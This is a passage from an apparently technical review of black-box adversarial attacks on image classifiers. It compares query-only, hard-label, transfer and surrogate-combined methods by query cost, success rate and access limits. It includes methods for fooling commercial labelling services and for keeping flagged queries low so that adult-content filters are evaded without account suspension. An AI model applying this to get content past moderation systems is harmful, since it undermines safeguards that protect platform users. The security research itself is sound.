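| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
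| Top class with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack needed about four times as many queries with only the top score as with full scores, and more than 200 times as many with only the label. The label-only figure comes from 100 images instead of 1,000. Most of the label-only queries go to estimating a substitute score from the labels. Each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate needs 50 queries, so every step takes 2,500.

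The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that didn't add up to 1. In a single demonstration, at a bound of 0.1, they started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They compare their success rate of about 94% with the 18% that transfer achieved on Clarifai in the 2016 experiments. But the 94% comes from InceptionV3, with tens of thousands of queries per image, while the attack on Clarifai used none of the service's answers.

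### Searching along the boundary

Labels are much more informative near a class boundary, where a tiny change can flip the answer. Boundary Attack, the first method to exploit this, starts from an image that the target already gets wrong and moves along the boundary towards the original image. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries on ImageNet and that later methods reduced this by a factor of ten to a thousand.

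Many of these later methods estimate which way the boundary faces. Suppose the current image x_b lies on the boundary. The attacker submits x_b + δuᵢ for random directions uᵢ and a small δ, and sets φᵢ to +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

(1/q) · Σᵢ φᵢ · uᵢ

Directions that lead into the wrong class count positively and the others negatively, so the average points across the boundary.

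For a flat boundary and q much smaller than d, the cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about √(2/π) · √(q/d), or 0.80 · √(q/d). With d = 150,528, 200 labels give about 0.029, slightly better than the 0.026 from 200 score queries, because two-sided differences use two queries for each direction. So at the boundary a label can be as useful as a score. But the attacker has to find the boundary first and return to it after every step. A binary search does this by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a correctly and an incorrectly classified image, and takes about ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two starting images. Real boundaries also curve, which makes the estimate less accurate.

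RayS, another hard-label method, doesn't estimate any direction. It considers only patterns that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and looks for the pattern d with the smallest boundary distance

g(d) = the smallest r for which f(x + r · d) ≠ y

It starts by moving every value up, then flips the signs of these changes in half of the image, then in quarters and smaller and smaller blocks, keeping each flip that reduces g. A successor, ADBA, compares pairs of flips at the current distance, which avoids a full binary search for each flip.

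### Hard-label results in 2026

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' method, DPAttack, keeps this scheme but starts from a better pattern. It measures how strongly fine and coarse detail vary in the original image, generates random noise with the same mix, and keeps only the sign of each value. This requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the pattern crossed the boundary at an average change of 0.078 per pixel value, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern. The attack then flips whole runs of neighbouring pixels that have the same sign, which reduces the search from about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs.

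The success rates below are for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a bound of 0.05.

| Query budget | DPAttack | ADBA | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 89.5% |

The test used only 200 images, so small differences mean little, but the gap at 50 queries is far too large to be due to chance. The perturbation bound is fairly large, at nearly 13/255. A version with a fixed block size succeeded 37% of the time with only ten queries, though Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose the size that had worked best in their tests.

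DPAttack succeeded less often against other targets. Against a large CLIP model on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings, it succeeded 39.5% of the time with 50 queries and 78.5% with 1,000. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, it succeeded 48.5% of the time with 1,000 queries.

The researchers also attacked four commercial labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. At the same bound of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. These rates may overstate how often the attack caused a mistake, because a photograph can have several correct labels, and the new label may be one of them.

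Targeted attacks that use only labels still need many more queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sign patterns and reports the following success rates on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Target's task | Bound | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
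| ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet attack could change each pixel by up to four times as much as DPAttack could, yet it succeeded less often with 5,000 queries than DPAttack did with 50. RayS, which starts without a picture of the chosen class, never succeeded on ImageNet within 5,000 queries.

The main difficulty is finding a starting pattern that reaches the chosen class at any distance. Yuan and colleagues built each pattern from the signs of the difference between the original image and a photograph of the chosen class. On ImageNet, about 10% of these patterns reached the class, compared with 0.5% when the photograph showed something else. GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of its reference photograph by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise, and tests each variant's pattern with one query.

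In 100 trials on ImageNet, only 55% of sets of 200 patterns contained one that worked, even when the researchers kept the most varied patterns. If each pattern had an independent 10% chance, a set would almost certainly contain one that worked, so some pairs of image and class must be much harder than others, and repeated attempts help less with them. Using 30 reference photographs instead of one raised the success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

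### What sets the query budget

The simplest limit on queries is their price. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions from its detector of sexual images, after the first 2,500. At that rate, their median attack with full scores would cost about $22 per image and their label-only attack about $6,500. An attack that needs 100 queries would be free because it would fall within the first 2,500 predictions.

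Under a rate limit, an attack that needs more queries takes longer. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, which allowed each account 2,400 posts a day. An attacker with one account who learned one answer from each post would need about five days for 11,550 queries and about three years for 2.7 million.

A service that penalises certain inputs can impose a much tighter limit than either. On X, an account faced suspension after roughly five to ten violations of the rules on adult content. In an ordinary hard-label attack, the filter still recognises the forbidden image in about half the queries, so an account with a limit of ten violations would last for about 20 posts. Owners can also watch for suspicious series of similar queries.

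The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of an attack's difficulty when some answers set the attacker back more than others. According to Salmani and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) were the first to address this, with attacks that reduce the number of flagged queries. They replaced binary search with a more cautious search that approaches the boundary from the side where queries are not flagged. Salmani and colleagues object that the method ignores the burden of making unflagged queries. By their estimate, it can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the flagged queries would use up about ten accounts and the unflagged ones about 400.

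They propose minimising the total cost instead:

total cost = c* · (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries)

where c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Their search doesn't test the midpoint of the remaining interval. It tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the safe end.

If c* = 9 and the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a midpoint test is flagged half the time, costs 5 on average and yields one bit of information. The cautious test has a 10% chance of being flagged, so it costs 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8 on average, but it yields only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. Its average cost per bit is therefore 3.8, compared with 5 for the midpoint test. The advantage grows with c*. At c* = 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the cautious search in the group's experiment.

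They adjust the boundary estimate in a similar way, by sampling around a point slightly inside the safe region and giving flagged answers more weight. They report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings. This helps an attacker who can tolerate some flagged queries, but not one whose first flagged input sets off an alarm.

### How much access owners give

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They asked what outsiders can see of these systems and how many queries outsiders can make.

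| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Of the respondents who reported some access, about a third allowed fewer than 100 queries and another third set no limit. The research that the group compared with these answers concentrated on attacks with 100 to 1,000 queries, a range that fewer than 5% of respondents reported. Eight papers described such attacks, and only two described attacks with fewer than 100 queries. DPAttack's results at 50 queries suggest that this gap between research and practice has since narrowed for untargeted attacks. The targeted attacks by Yuan and colleagues would still need a system that allows many or unlimited queries.

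A further 7.4% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the model's outputs or anything else about it. With no outputs to learn from, an attacker has to rely on transfer. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this case. Their survey also supports the idea that many targets are built on public models, since 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned models from third parties.

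The survey is only a rough guide to image classifiers. It covered AI systems of all kinds, and the researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. A stated query limit is also a poor guide to how many queries an attacker can make if they can open new accounts cheaply.

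### Lower bounds on the number of queries

The attacks above show how many queries are enough, but a better method might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) prove lower limits on the number of queries any method needs to attack some simple classifiers.

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the data is distributed, what the correct labels are and which learning algorithm the owner used, but doesn't know the training set or any random choices made during training. The target model assigns inputs to one of two classes and returns only labels. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that specifies a change within an ℓ₂ bound for every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker can, for 99% of training sets, cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow.

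The basic argument counts outcomes. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can distinguish at most 2^q cases and so can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose no single rule works on more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then all the rules together cover at most 2^q · s of them. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

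If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of success needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke conclude that unpredictable class boundaries protect a model against an attacker who can make only a few queries.

They apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. For data on two parallel lines in a plane, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples to come close to the damage that full knowledge allows. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, so a query in one place gives no information about distant places. A classifier that separates the same data with one straight line is much easier to attack, because two binary searches locate the line regardless of the number of training examples.

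Their other example is a small neural network that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They prove that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d for a simplified model of the network's errors, and they conjecture that the same is true for the network itself. They expect about d² queries to be enough, because it takes about d² numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

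A more general theorem relates the number of queries an attacker needs to the model's accuracy. Let δ be the model's ordinary error rate and η the error rate that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. Suppose that, for any given point near the data, training produces a model that is wrong there with probability at most C · δ. Then the attacker needs at least log₂(η / (3Cδ)) queries. With η = 0.5 and C = 1, an error rate of 1% gives a minimum of only five queries. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which other researchers estimated for the sphere network, raises the minimum only to 64.

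Image classifiers probably don't meet the theorem's condition in any useful form. In Katzir and Elovici's experiment with CIFAR-10 models that differed only in their starting weights, an adversarial example made on one model fooled 36% of the others on average. If models trained on different samples behave similarly, then C · δ must be at least 0.36, and the guarantee falls below zero. Transfer is incompatible with this kind of protection because it depends on points near the data that many possible models get wrong.

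These bounds are also for queries per model, whereas the attack results are for queries per image. An attacker who had learned a small model's entire boundary could attack any number of images without further queries.

The counting argument also shows how a stand-in can help. The bound comes from the attacker's uncertainty about which classifier training produced. If training involves no randomness, an attacker who knows the algorithm and the training set can compute the target without any queries. An attacker who has only the base model, or a model trained for the same task, knows less but can still tell before the first query that some targets are much more likely than others. A single rule can then work on a larger share of the likely targets, so the minimum number of queries falls.

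## Using a public model to save queries

Query-only attacks start from random changes because they have no information about which changes are likely to work. An attacker who also has a stand-in model can use it to generate a starating image or choose search directions. With several stand-ins, the attacker can use the target's outputs to decide how much weight to give each one, and can also train a stand-in on those outputs. The best of these combined methods need only a handful of queries for an untargeted attack on an undefended ImageNet model.

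### What a stand-in's gradient is worth in queries

Let p be the stand-in's input gradient scaled to length 1, v the target's gradient, and a the gradient similarity between them. Suppose the attacker measures the target's slope along p and along q random directions at right angles to p and to each other. A share a² of ‖v‖² lies along p. The rest lies in the other d − 1 dimensions, and each random direction picks up 1/(d − 1) of it on average. For the best direction that the attacker can build from these measurements,

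E[cos²θ] = a² + (1 − a²) · q/(d − 1)

Using q random directions alone gives an expected squared cosine of about q/d with the hidden model's gradient, so the public model's gradient p, whose cosine similarity is a, matches about a²d random directions. For example, with an invented similarity of a = 0.1 and an image of d = 150,528 values, p matches about 1,505 random directions, which would take 3,010 queries with two-sided differences. Adding 50 random directions to p raises the cosine only from 0.100 to 0.102.

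Real similarities are lower, averaging 0.01 to 0.04 between the public ImageNet models that Liu, Chen and colleagues compared. At a = 0.02, p is as useful as about 60 random directions. Adding 50 random directions to p raises the cosine from 0.020 to 0.027, so the stand-in and the queries contribute about equally. The attacker gains this benefit at every step, because computing p takes no queries.

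Image size also matters. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* reports similarities close to zero for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and does not use the stand-in's gradient to steer a search. That was probably the right choice for images that small, because a similarity of 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions is about as useful as one random direction.

### Starting from a transfer attack

Using the stand-ins to choose where the search begins worked better. The attacker needs stand-ins trained for the same task as the target and, in these tests, scores from the target. The attack makes an adversarial example that fools all the stand-ins and submits it to the target. If the example works, the attack has used one query for that image. If it fails, a query-only attack starts from the failed example, with the perturbation bound still measured from the original photograph. The idea is that even a failed example is usually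 closer than the photograph to the class the attacker wants.

The researchers tried this with NES and with AutoZOOM, another method that estimates gradients along random directions. The attacks targeted the class the model ranked least likely. The query columns give the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of adversarial examples found.

| Target's task | Success of transfer alone | Query method | Queries, starting from the original | Queries, starting from the transfer example |
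|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| Handwritten digits | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

On the two easier tasks, much of the saving comes from images that transferred outright. But the failed examples also helped. Even without the images that transferred, AutoZOOM's average on the digits fell from 3,248 queries to 770.

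The attacks on ImageNet saved only 32% and 23% of queries. These figures don't support the paper's claim that every attack on an undefended model needed at least a third fewer queries.

This approach saves far fewer queries when the stand-ins and the target have different weaknesses. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, undefended stand-ins saved less than 4% of the queries in untargeted attacks. Two adversarially trained stand-ins saved 20.5% with AutoZOOM and 32.1% with NES. But against an undefended target, the same two stand-ins reduced AutoZOOM's saving from 77.1% to 35.7%. The researchers tried all 31 combinations of their five stand-ins and found none that transferred well to both kinds of target, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained has to guess which stand-ins to use.

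In Awad and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained stand-ins usually worked better than standard ones, even against standard targets. But those attacks were untargeted, while the attacks on the undefended model here had to make it predict one specific, unlikely class.

Stand-ins can also help an attacker decide which images to attack first. If the attacker has 100 ImageNet photographs and needs adversarial examples from any ten of them, starting with the most promising ones takes over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order. This doesn't help an attacker who must alter one particular photograph.

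### Searching along the stand-in's gradient

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to use the stand-in's gradient throughout the search. The attacker has one stand-in and gets scores from the target.

The attacker first estimates a, the cosine of the angle between the public model's gradient direction p and the hidden model's gradient v. The slope measured along p is a · ‖v‖, so the attacker must divide it by ‖v‖ to get a. To estimate ‖v‖, the attacker measures slopes along ten random directions. The square of each slope is ‖v‖²/d on average, where d is the number of input dimensions, so d times the mean of the squares estimates ‖v‖².

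Next, the attacker draws random unit vectors ξᵢ at right angles to p and measures slopes along

uᵢ = √λ · p + √(1 − λ) · ξᵢ

where λ sets how far the directions lean towards p. Cheng and colleagues derived the best λ for given values of a, q and d. It reaches 1 when

a² ≥ (2q − 1) / (d + 2q − 2)

and the attacker then follows p without sending any more queries for that gradient. With q = 50 and InceptionV3's 268,203 input values, this happens once a reaches about 0.019, which is well within the range measured between public models.

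The experiments used untargeted attacks on ImageNet models, with a ResNet-152 stand-in, a limit of 10,000 queries, and an ℓ₂ bound that allows a root-mean-square change of about 8/255 per pixel value. The stand-in cut the average number of queries from 1,309 to 745 on InceptionV3, from 749 to 331 on VGG-16, and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50. Nearly every attack succeeded with or without it. Fixing λ at 0.5 saved much less, with an average of 1,119 queries on InceptionV3. Using the stand-in and also changing pixels in blocks reduced the averages to between 232 and 649.

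The public model's gradient was most useful early in the attack. As the attack continued, that gradient became less similar to the hidden model's, and the method relied more on random directions.

### Testing whole steps

In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) argue that earlier combined attacks were too cautious about transfer. Their method, GFCS, takes a step of fixed length along the stand-in's gradient instead of estimating the target's, then queries the target to check whether the step has moved the image closer to an error. If not, it tries the same step in the opposite direction. It keeps any step that helps, pulls the image back within the bound if necessary, and recomputes the gradient at the new point.

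If steps along every available stand-in's gradient fail, GFCS tries a random weighted sum of the gradients of a stand-in's class scores. It keeps drawing new weights until a step helps, then returns to the ordinary gradient. For InceptionV3, this fallback search covers 1,000 dimensions, one for each class, instead of the input image's 268,203.

Lord and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 images per target, using the same ResNet-152 stand-in, bound and query limit as the 2019 tests. The table gives median queries, with success rates in brackets.

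| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, retuned | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

GFCS can reach these low medians even when the gradients are almost at right angles because each query tests a step that the attack can keep, whereas a slope measurement moves the image a tiny distance and only yields information. Long steps also help because the models have similar boundaries, which let attacks transfer over larger changes than gradient similarity describes. Step length also mattered for another method in the comparison, whose median on VGG-16 fell from 117 queries to 15 when its steps were made ten times longer.

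The fallback is essential with a single stand-in. Without it, GFCS succeeded on only 58.55% of images for VGG-16 and 38.25% for InceptionV3. With four stand-ins, the attack without the fallback reached 80.20% on InceptionV3, and the median for the full method fell from 18 queries to 9. The medians don't reflect the long tail of images that need the fallback, which typically take many more queries.

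Lord and colleagues also tested whether a good fixed set of search directions could replace the stand-in. They collected adversarial examples, extracted the main directions in which these differed from the original images, and searched along those. This did about as well as searching along generic wave patterns, and much worse than GFCS. The stand-in probably helps mainly because it gives a new direction for each image and each point in the search.

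The targets and stand-ins in these experiments were all public convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the same 1,000 classes. GFCS would probably do worse against a model that has learned different features. Lord and colleagues say it is controversial whether a real attacker would have both a stand-in and the target's scores, and they take no position.

### Using the gradient when the target returns only labels

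*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to hard-label feedback. Like RayS, its method, Prior-OPT, searches for the direction θ in which the target's boundary is nearest to the image. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction requires a binary search, but a single query shows whether turning θ slightly would shorten that distance. The attacker turns θ, moves the old distance from the image in the new direction, and checks the label. If the label is still correct, the boundary is further away in the new direction.

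The attacker uses the stand-in to get a suggested direction for the turn. To do this, the attacker finds the stand-in's boundary along θ, which requires no queries to the target, and computes the gradient of the stand-in's class scores there. The attacker also tries random turns, each of which takes one query, and adds them up with plus or minus signs to form one combined direction. The attacker then uses binary searches to measure precisely how fast the distance changes along the stand-in's direction and the combined one, and weights the two accordingly.

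Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant that uses fewer queries, tests the stand-in's direction with one query and gives it the same weight as each random direction, so it benefits little from a good stand-in. If the stand-in's direction were exactly right but was one of 200 equally weighted directions, the final direction would have a cosine of only 1/√200, or about 0.07, with the true gradient.

The next table gives the average ℓ₂ distance between the original images and their adversarial examples in untargeted attacks with Prior-OPT. The rows without a stand-in are for Sign-OPT, the method Prior-OPT builds on. For images of this size, Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful if the distance is below about 12.3.

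| Target | Stand-ins | After 2,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | One | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Five | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | None | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| Swin Transformer | One | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Swin Transformer | Five | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| Vision Transformer | None | 25.3 | 4.6 |
| Vision Transformer | ResNet-50 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
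| Vision Transformer | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 11.3 | 3.6 |

A convolutional stand-in helped little against a vision transformer, and after 10,000 queries the result was slightly worse than without it. Adding ConViT, which is also a transformer, improved the result by more than this loss.

According to Ma and colleagues' theory, nearly any stand-in should improve the estimate. For d = 150,528, a similarity above roughly 0.002 is enough, which is less than the typical cosine of a random direction. But that comparison holds the number of directions fixed, not the number of queries. The precise measurements need extra binary searches, which probably use more queries than a poor stand-in saves.

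Targeted attacks on the vision transformer also ended up worse with Prior-OPT. After 20,000 queries, the average distance was 8.3 without a stand-in and 12.7 with both stand-ins, although the variant that uses fewer queries per step reached 7.5 with both.

Ma and colleagues also tried starting the search from a transfer attack. On Inception-v4, this reduced the average distance after 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 12.2. After 10,000 queries, however, starting from random directions gave a slightly smaller distance, 4.0 compared with 4.5. A transfer start is therefore most useful to an attacker who can make relatively few queries.

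### Letting the answers weight the stand-ins

All the attacks above search over changes to the image. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, search over combinations of stand-ins instead. Their method, BASES, gives each stand-in gᵢ a weight wᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1, and makes an image x′ that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · L(gᵢ, x′, t)

within the perturbation bound, where t is the class the attacker wants. The first image uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker picks one stand-in and makes two new images, one with that stand-in's weight raised and one with it lowered. The attacker submits both, keeps the weights that brought the target closer to t, and moves on to another stand-in. With 20 stand-ins, the search has 20 dimensions.

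Cai and colleagues took 20 stand-ins from PyTorch's collection of 56 ImageNet classifiers and attacked other models in it. The results below are for targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with each pixel value changed by at most 16/255. The limit was 50 queries for BASES and 500 for GFCS.

| Target | GFCS, success | GFCS, mean queries | BASES, success | BASES, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.1% | 101 | 95.9% | 3.0 |
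| DenseNet-121 | 95.2% | 76 | 99.4% | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 92.9% | 86 | 99.7% | 1.8 |

The 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues almost never succeeded in this test.

Much of BASES's success comes from the stand-ins rather than the queries. On VGG-19, 54% of the attacks worked at the first query, when all the weights were still equal, and the search raised this to 96%. Untargeted attacks took 1.2 queries on average. Any image that fails at first needs at least one more query, so about 80% or more must have worked immediately, as ordinary transfer attacks.

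The stand-ins also included close relatives of every target in the table: two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt. The attack was much weaker with only four stand-ins. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of varied public models could limit the method on other tasks.

For targets that return only labels, the attacker ran the weight search on VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target and saved every image it produced. The attacker then submitted these images to the real target in order until one worked. The attacker used the target's answers only to decide when to stop, so this is a series of transfer attacks. It succeeded almost every time on five of six targets, with 100 images each. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, success reached only 63%, up from 18% at the first query, even though the stand-ins included a smaller vision transformer.

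Their test on a commercial service used 100 photographs that Google Cloud Vision labelled correctly, with a perturbation bound of 12/255. The untargeted attack changed the service's top label for 91% of them, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. An earlier combined attack, TREMBA, needed 8 in a similar test. The attack worked even though the service had its own labels and unknown training data, so the 20 stand-ins didn't have to share the target's classes. However, some of the new top labels may also have been correct, as in DPAttack's tests on such services.

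That was in 2022, and in 2026 DPAttack needed a median of only 21 to 23 queries against services from Google and others, at a similar bound and without a stand-in. The tests used different images and versions of the service, but they suggest that stand-ins now save an untargeted attacker perhaps 20 queries per image, down from thousands. Saving those 20 could still decide whether an attack succeeds if the service suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

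The attack needs few queries but more computing time. Making one image with 20 stand-in models took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card.

### Training a stand-in on the answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues' 2016 method, which trains a stand-in from scratch on the target's labels, has a different cost structure. The attacker spends the queries once and can then attack any number of images without more training queries. Doubling a set of n images ρ times takes n · 2^ρ queries. In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow slowed this growth by doubling the set only for the first σ rounds and then adding a random selection of κ new images in each later round. The total becomes

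n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With n = 100 and invented values of σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the 2016 success rates as 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. By 2019, however, the approach had been effective only on very small datasets, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks*.

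An attacker who already has a good stand-in can use the target's answers to adjust it. LeBA, a 2020 method that Lord and colleagues included in their comparison, mostly changes pixels where the stand-in's gradient is large and regularly tries a transfer attack. It also trains the stand-in to match the target's scores and how those scores change between queries. This training reduced the median number of queries from 30 to 8 on VGG-16 and from 59 to 27 on InceptionV3.

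Those medians cover only the 2,000 test images, not the 1,000 on which LeBA first adjusted its stand-in. GFCS needed no such preparation and had slightly lower medians. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* also tested retraining the stand-ins on the target's outputs and found no general benefit, though retraining helped considerably against an adversarially trained digit classifier. Retraining may therefore be most useful when the original stand-in is a poor match for the target.

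### A guarantee and its assumptions

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, use training to prove that an attack will succeed within a fixed number of rounds. Their attacker needs a collection of images but no public model. From 10,000 images, the attacker selects the 299 closest to the photograph x, asks the target to label them, and trains a small stand-in on these images and x. The attacker then makes an adversarial example z₁ on the stand-in and submits it. If it fails, the attacker adds z₁ and the target's label to the training data, retrains the stand-in, and looks for the next example z₂ in a smaller region around z₁. The regions keep shrinking, so after j rounds

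‖z_j − z_{j−1}‖∞ ≤ t^{j−1} · δ

where δ is the radius of the first region and t is a number slightly below 1.

Suppose the stand-in gives every training image the target's label, and that the top class's score always exceeds the next by more than 2ε. Suppose also that its scores never change by more than γ times the distance moved. Once z_j and z_{j−1} are less than ε/γ apart, the stand-in must give them the same label. It learned the label of z_{j−1} from the target, and it gets z_j wrong, because z_j is an adversarial example for it. So the target must have got z_{j−1} wrong too, which means that the attack had already succeeded. The number of rounds n satisfies

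t^{n−1} ≤ ε / (δγ)

The proof also assumes that the attacker can find an adversarial example for the stand-in in every round. If the target labels z_{j−1} correctly, the stand-in learns to do the same with a safe margin, and no input within ε/γ of that point can fool it. The search then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem can't guarantee success against every target, because a model that is right everywhere within the bound has no adversarial examples. Chistyakova and Pautov say that suitable training and choice of stand-in can satisfy the assumptions, and an attacker can at least notice when a search on the stand-in fails.

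The formula can also require more rounds than the query budget allows. The experiments used t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. With those settings and invented values of ε = 0.3 and γ = 30, the formula requires 252 rounds. The ImageNet tests allowed 500 queries, and labelling the first 300 images leaves only 200.

In those tests, the attack succeeded on all 100 images for each target. When it could see only labels, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.153 on ResNet-50 and 0.165 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.180 and 0.190 for the best competing method. But both of the new attack's averages exceed δ, the supposed limit, and Square Attack's average is twice its stated bound, so the reported distances may be unreliable.

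Even if the reported figures are accurate, the changes are large. DPAttack, which Chistyakova and Pautov did not include in their comparison, succeeded 92% of the time on a ResNet-50 with the same number of queries and changes bounded at only 0.05.

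## How the attacks compare under equal conditions

An attack's success rate depends on its method, but also on the target, the stand-ins, the perturbation bound, the goal and the query budget. Most researchers choose these conditions to suit their own attack. So the 92.6% that Wang and colleagues reached on celebrity faces and the 95.9% that Cai and colleagues reached on ImageNet don't show which attack is better. The published results do show what each kind of attack requires and where it tends to fail.

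| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target | Feedback used | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a known base | The base, the depth of the frozen layers and, for most targeted attacks, a picture of the chosen class | One per image; finding the base among seven took 70 with scores and 280 to 700 with labels | None, once the base is known | The owner retrained thoroughly, or froze only early layers |
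| Transfer from an independent model | A public model for the same or a similar task | One per image | None | The goal is targeted, the stand-in's design is unlike the target's, or the target is adversarially trained |
| Query-only | For targeted attacks without full scores, usually a picture of the chosen class | Tens to hundreds untargeted, thousands or more targeted | Scores or labels | The budget is small, or the service suspends accounts after a few suspicious inputs |
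| Combined | One or more public models, plus the target's answers | From one or two to several hundred untargeted | Usually scores, sometimes labels | The stand-ins don't resemble the target |

The query figures are typical of recent attacks on undefended models.

Neither the table nor the comparisons below show whether the target's own base or an independently trained classifier makes the better stand-in against the same target, because none of the comparisons includes an attack that matches frozen layers. The closest evidence comes from language models, where Tan and colleagues found that the target's own base worked better than unrelated public models. An equivalent test for image classifiers would involve attacking one fine-tuned face model twice under the same bound, once using VGG-Face as the stand-in and once using a separate classifier of the same 65 people.

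### Giving older attacks the same stand-ins

A new combined attack can look better than an older query-only attack simply because it uses stand-ins. Suya and colleagues tested for this effect with ODS-RGF, a 2020 method that estimates the target's gradient along varied directions taken from stand-ins. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF had compared it with Square Attack, a random search that uses no stand-in.

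Suya's group gave Square Attack the same four stand-ins and used them in the simplest way available. They made a transfer example for every image, then ran Square Attack only on the images whose examples had failed. The idea comes from *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, which predates ODS-RGF. The rest of the set-up followed the ODS-RGF paper.

| Attack | Stand-ins | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
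| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack alone, but more than ten times as many as the simple combination. The combination may have needed so few because the transfer example, which takes one query, succeeded on about 95% of images. If the other 5% then needed Square Attack's usual average of 2,317 queries, the overall average would be 1 + 0.05 · 2,317, or about 117. The failures were probably harder than average, in which case more than 95% of the images transferred.

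### What one confidence value adds to a label

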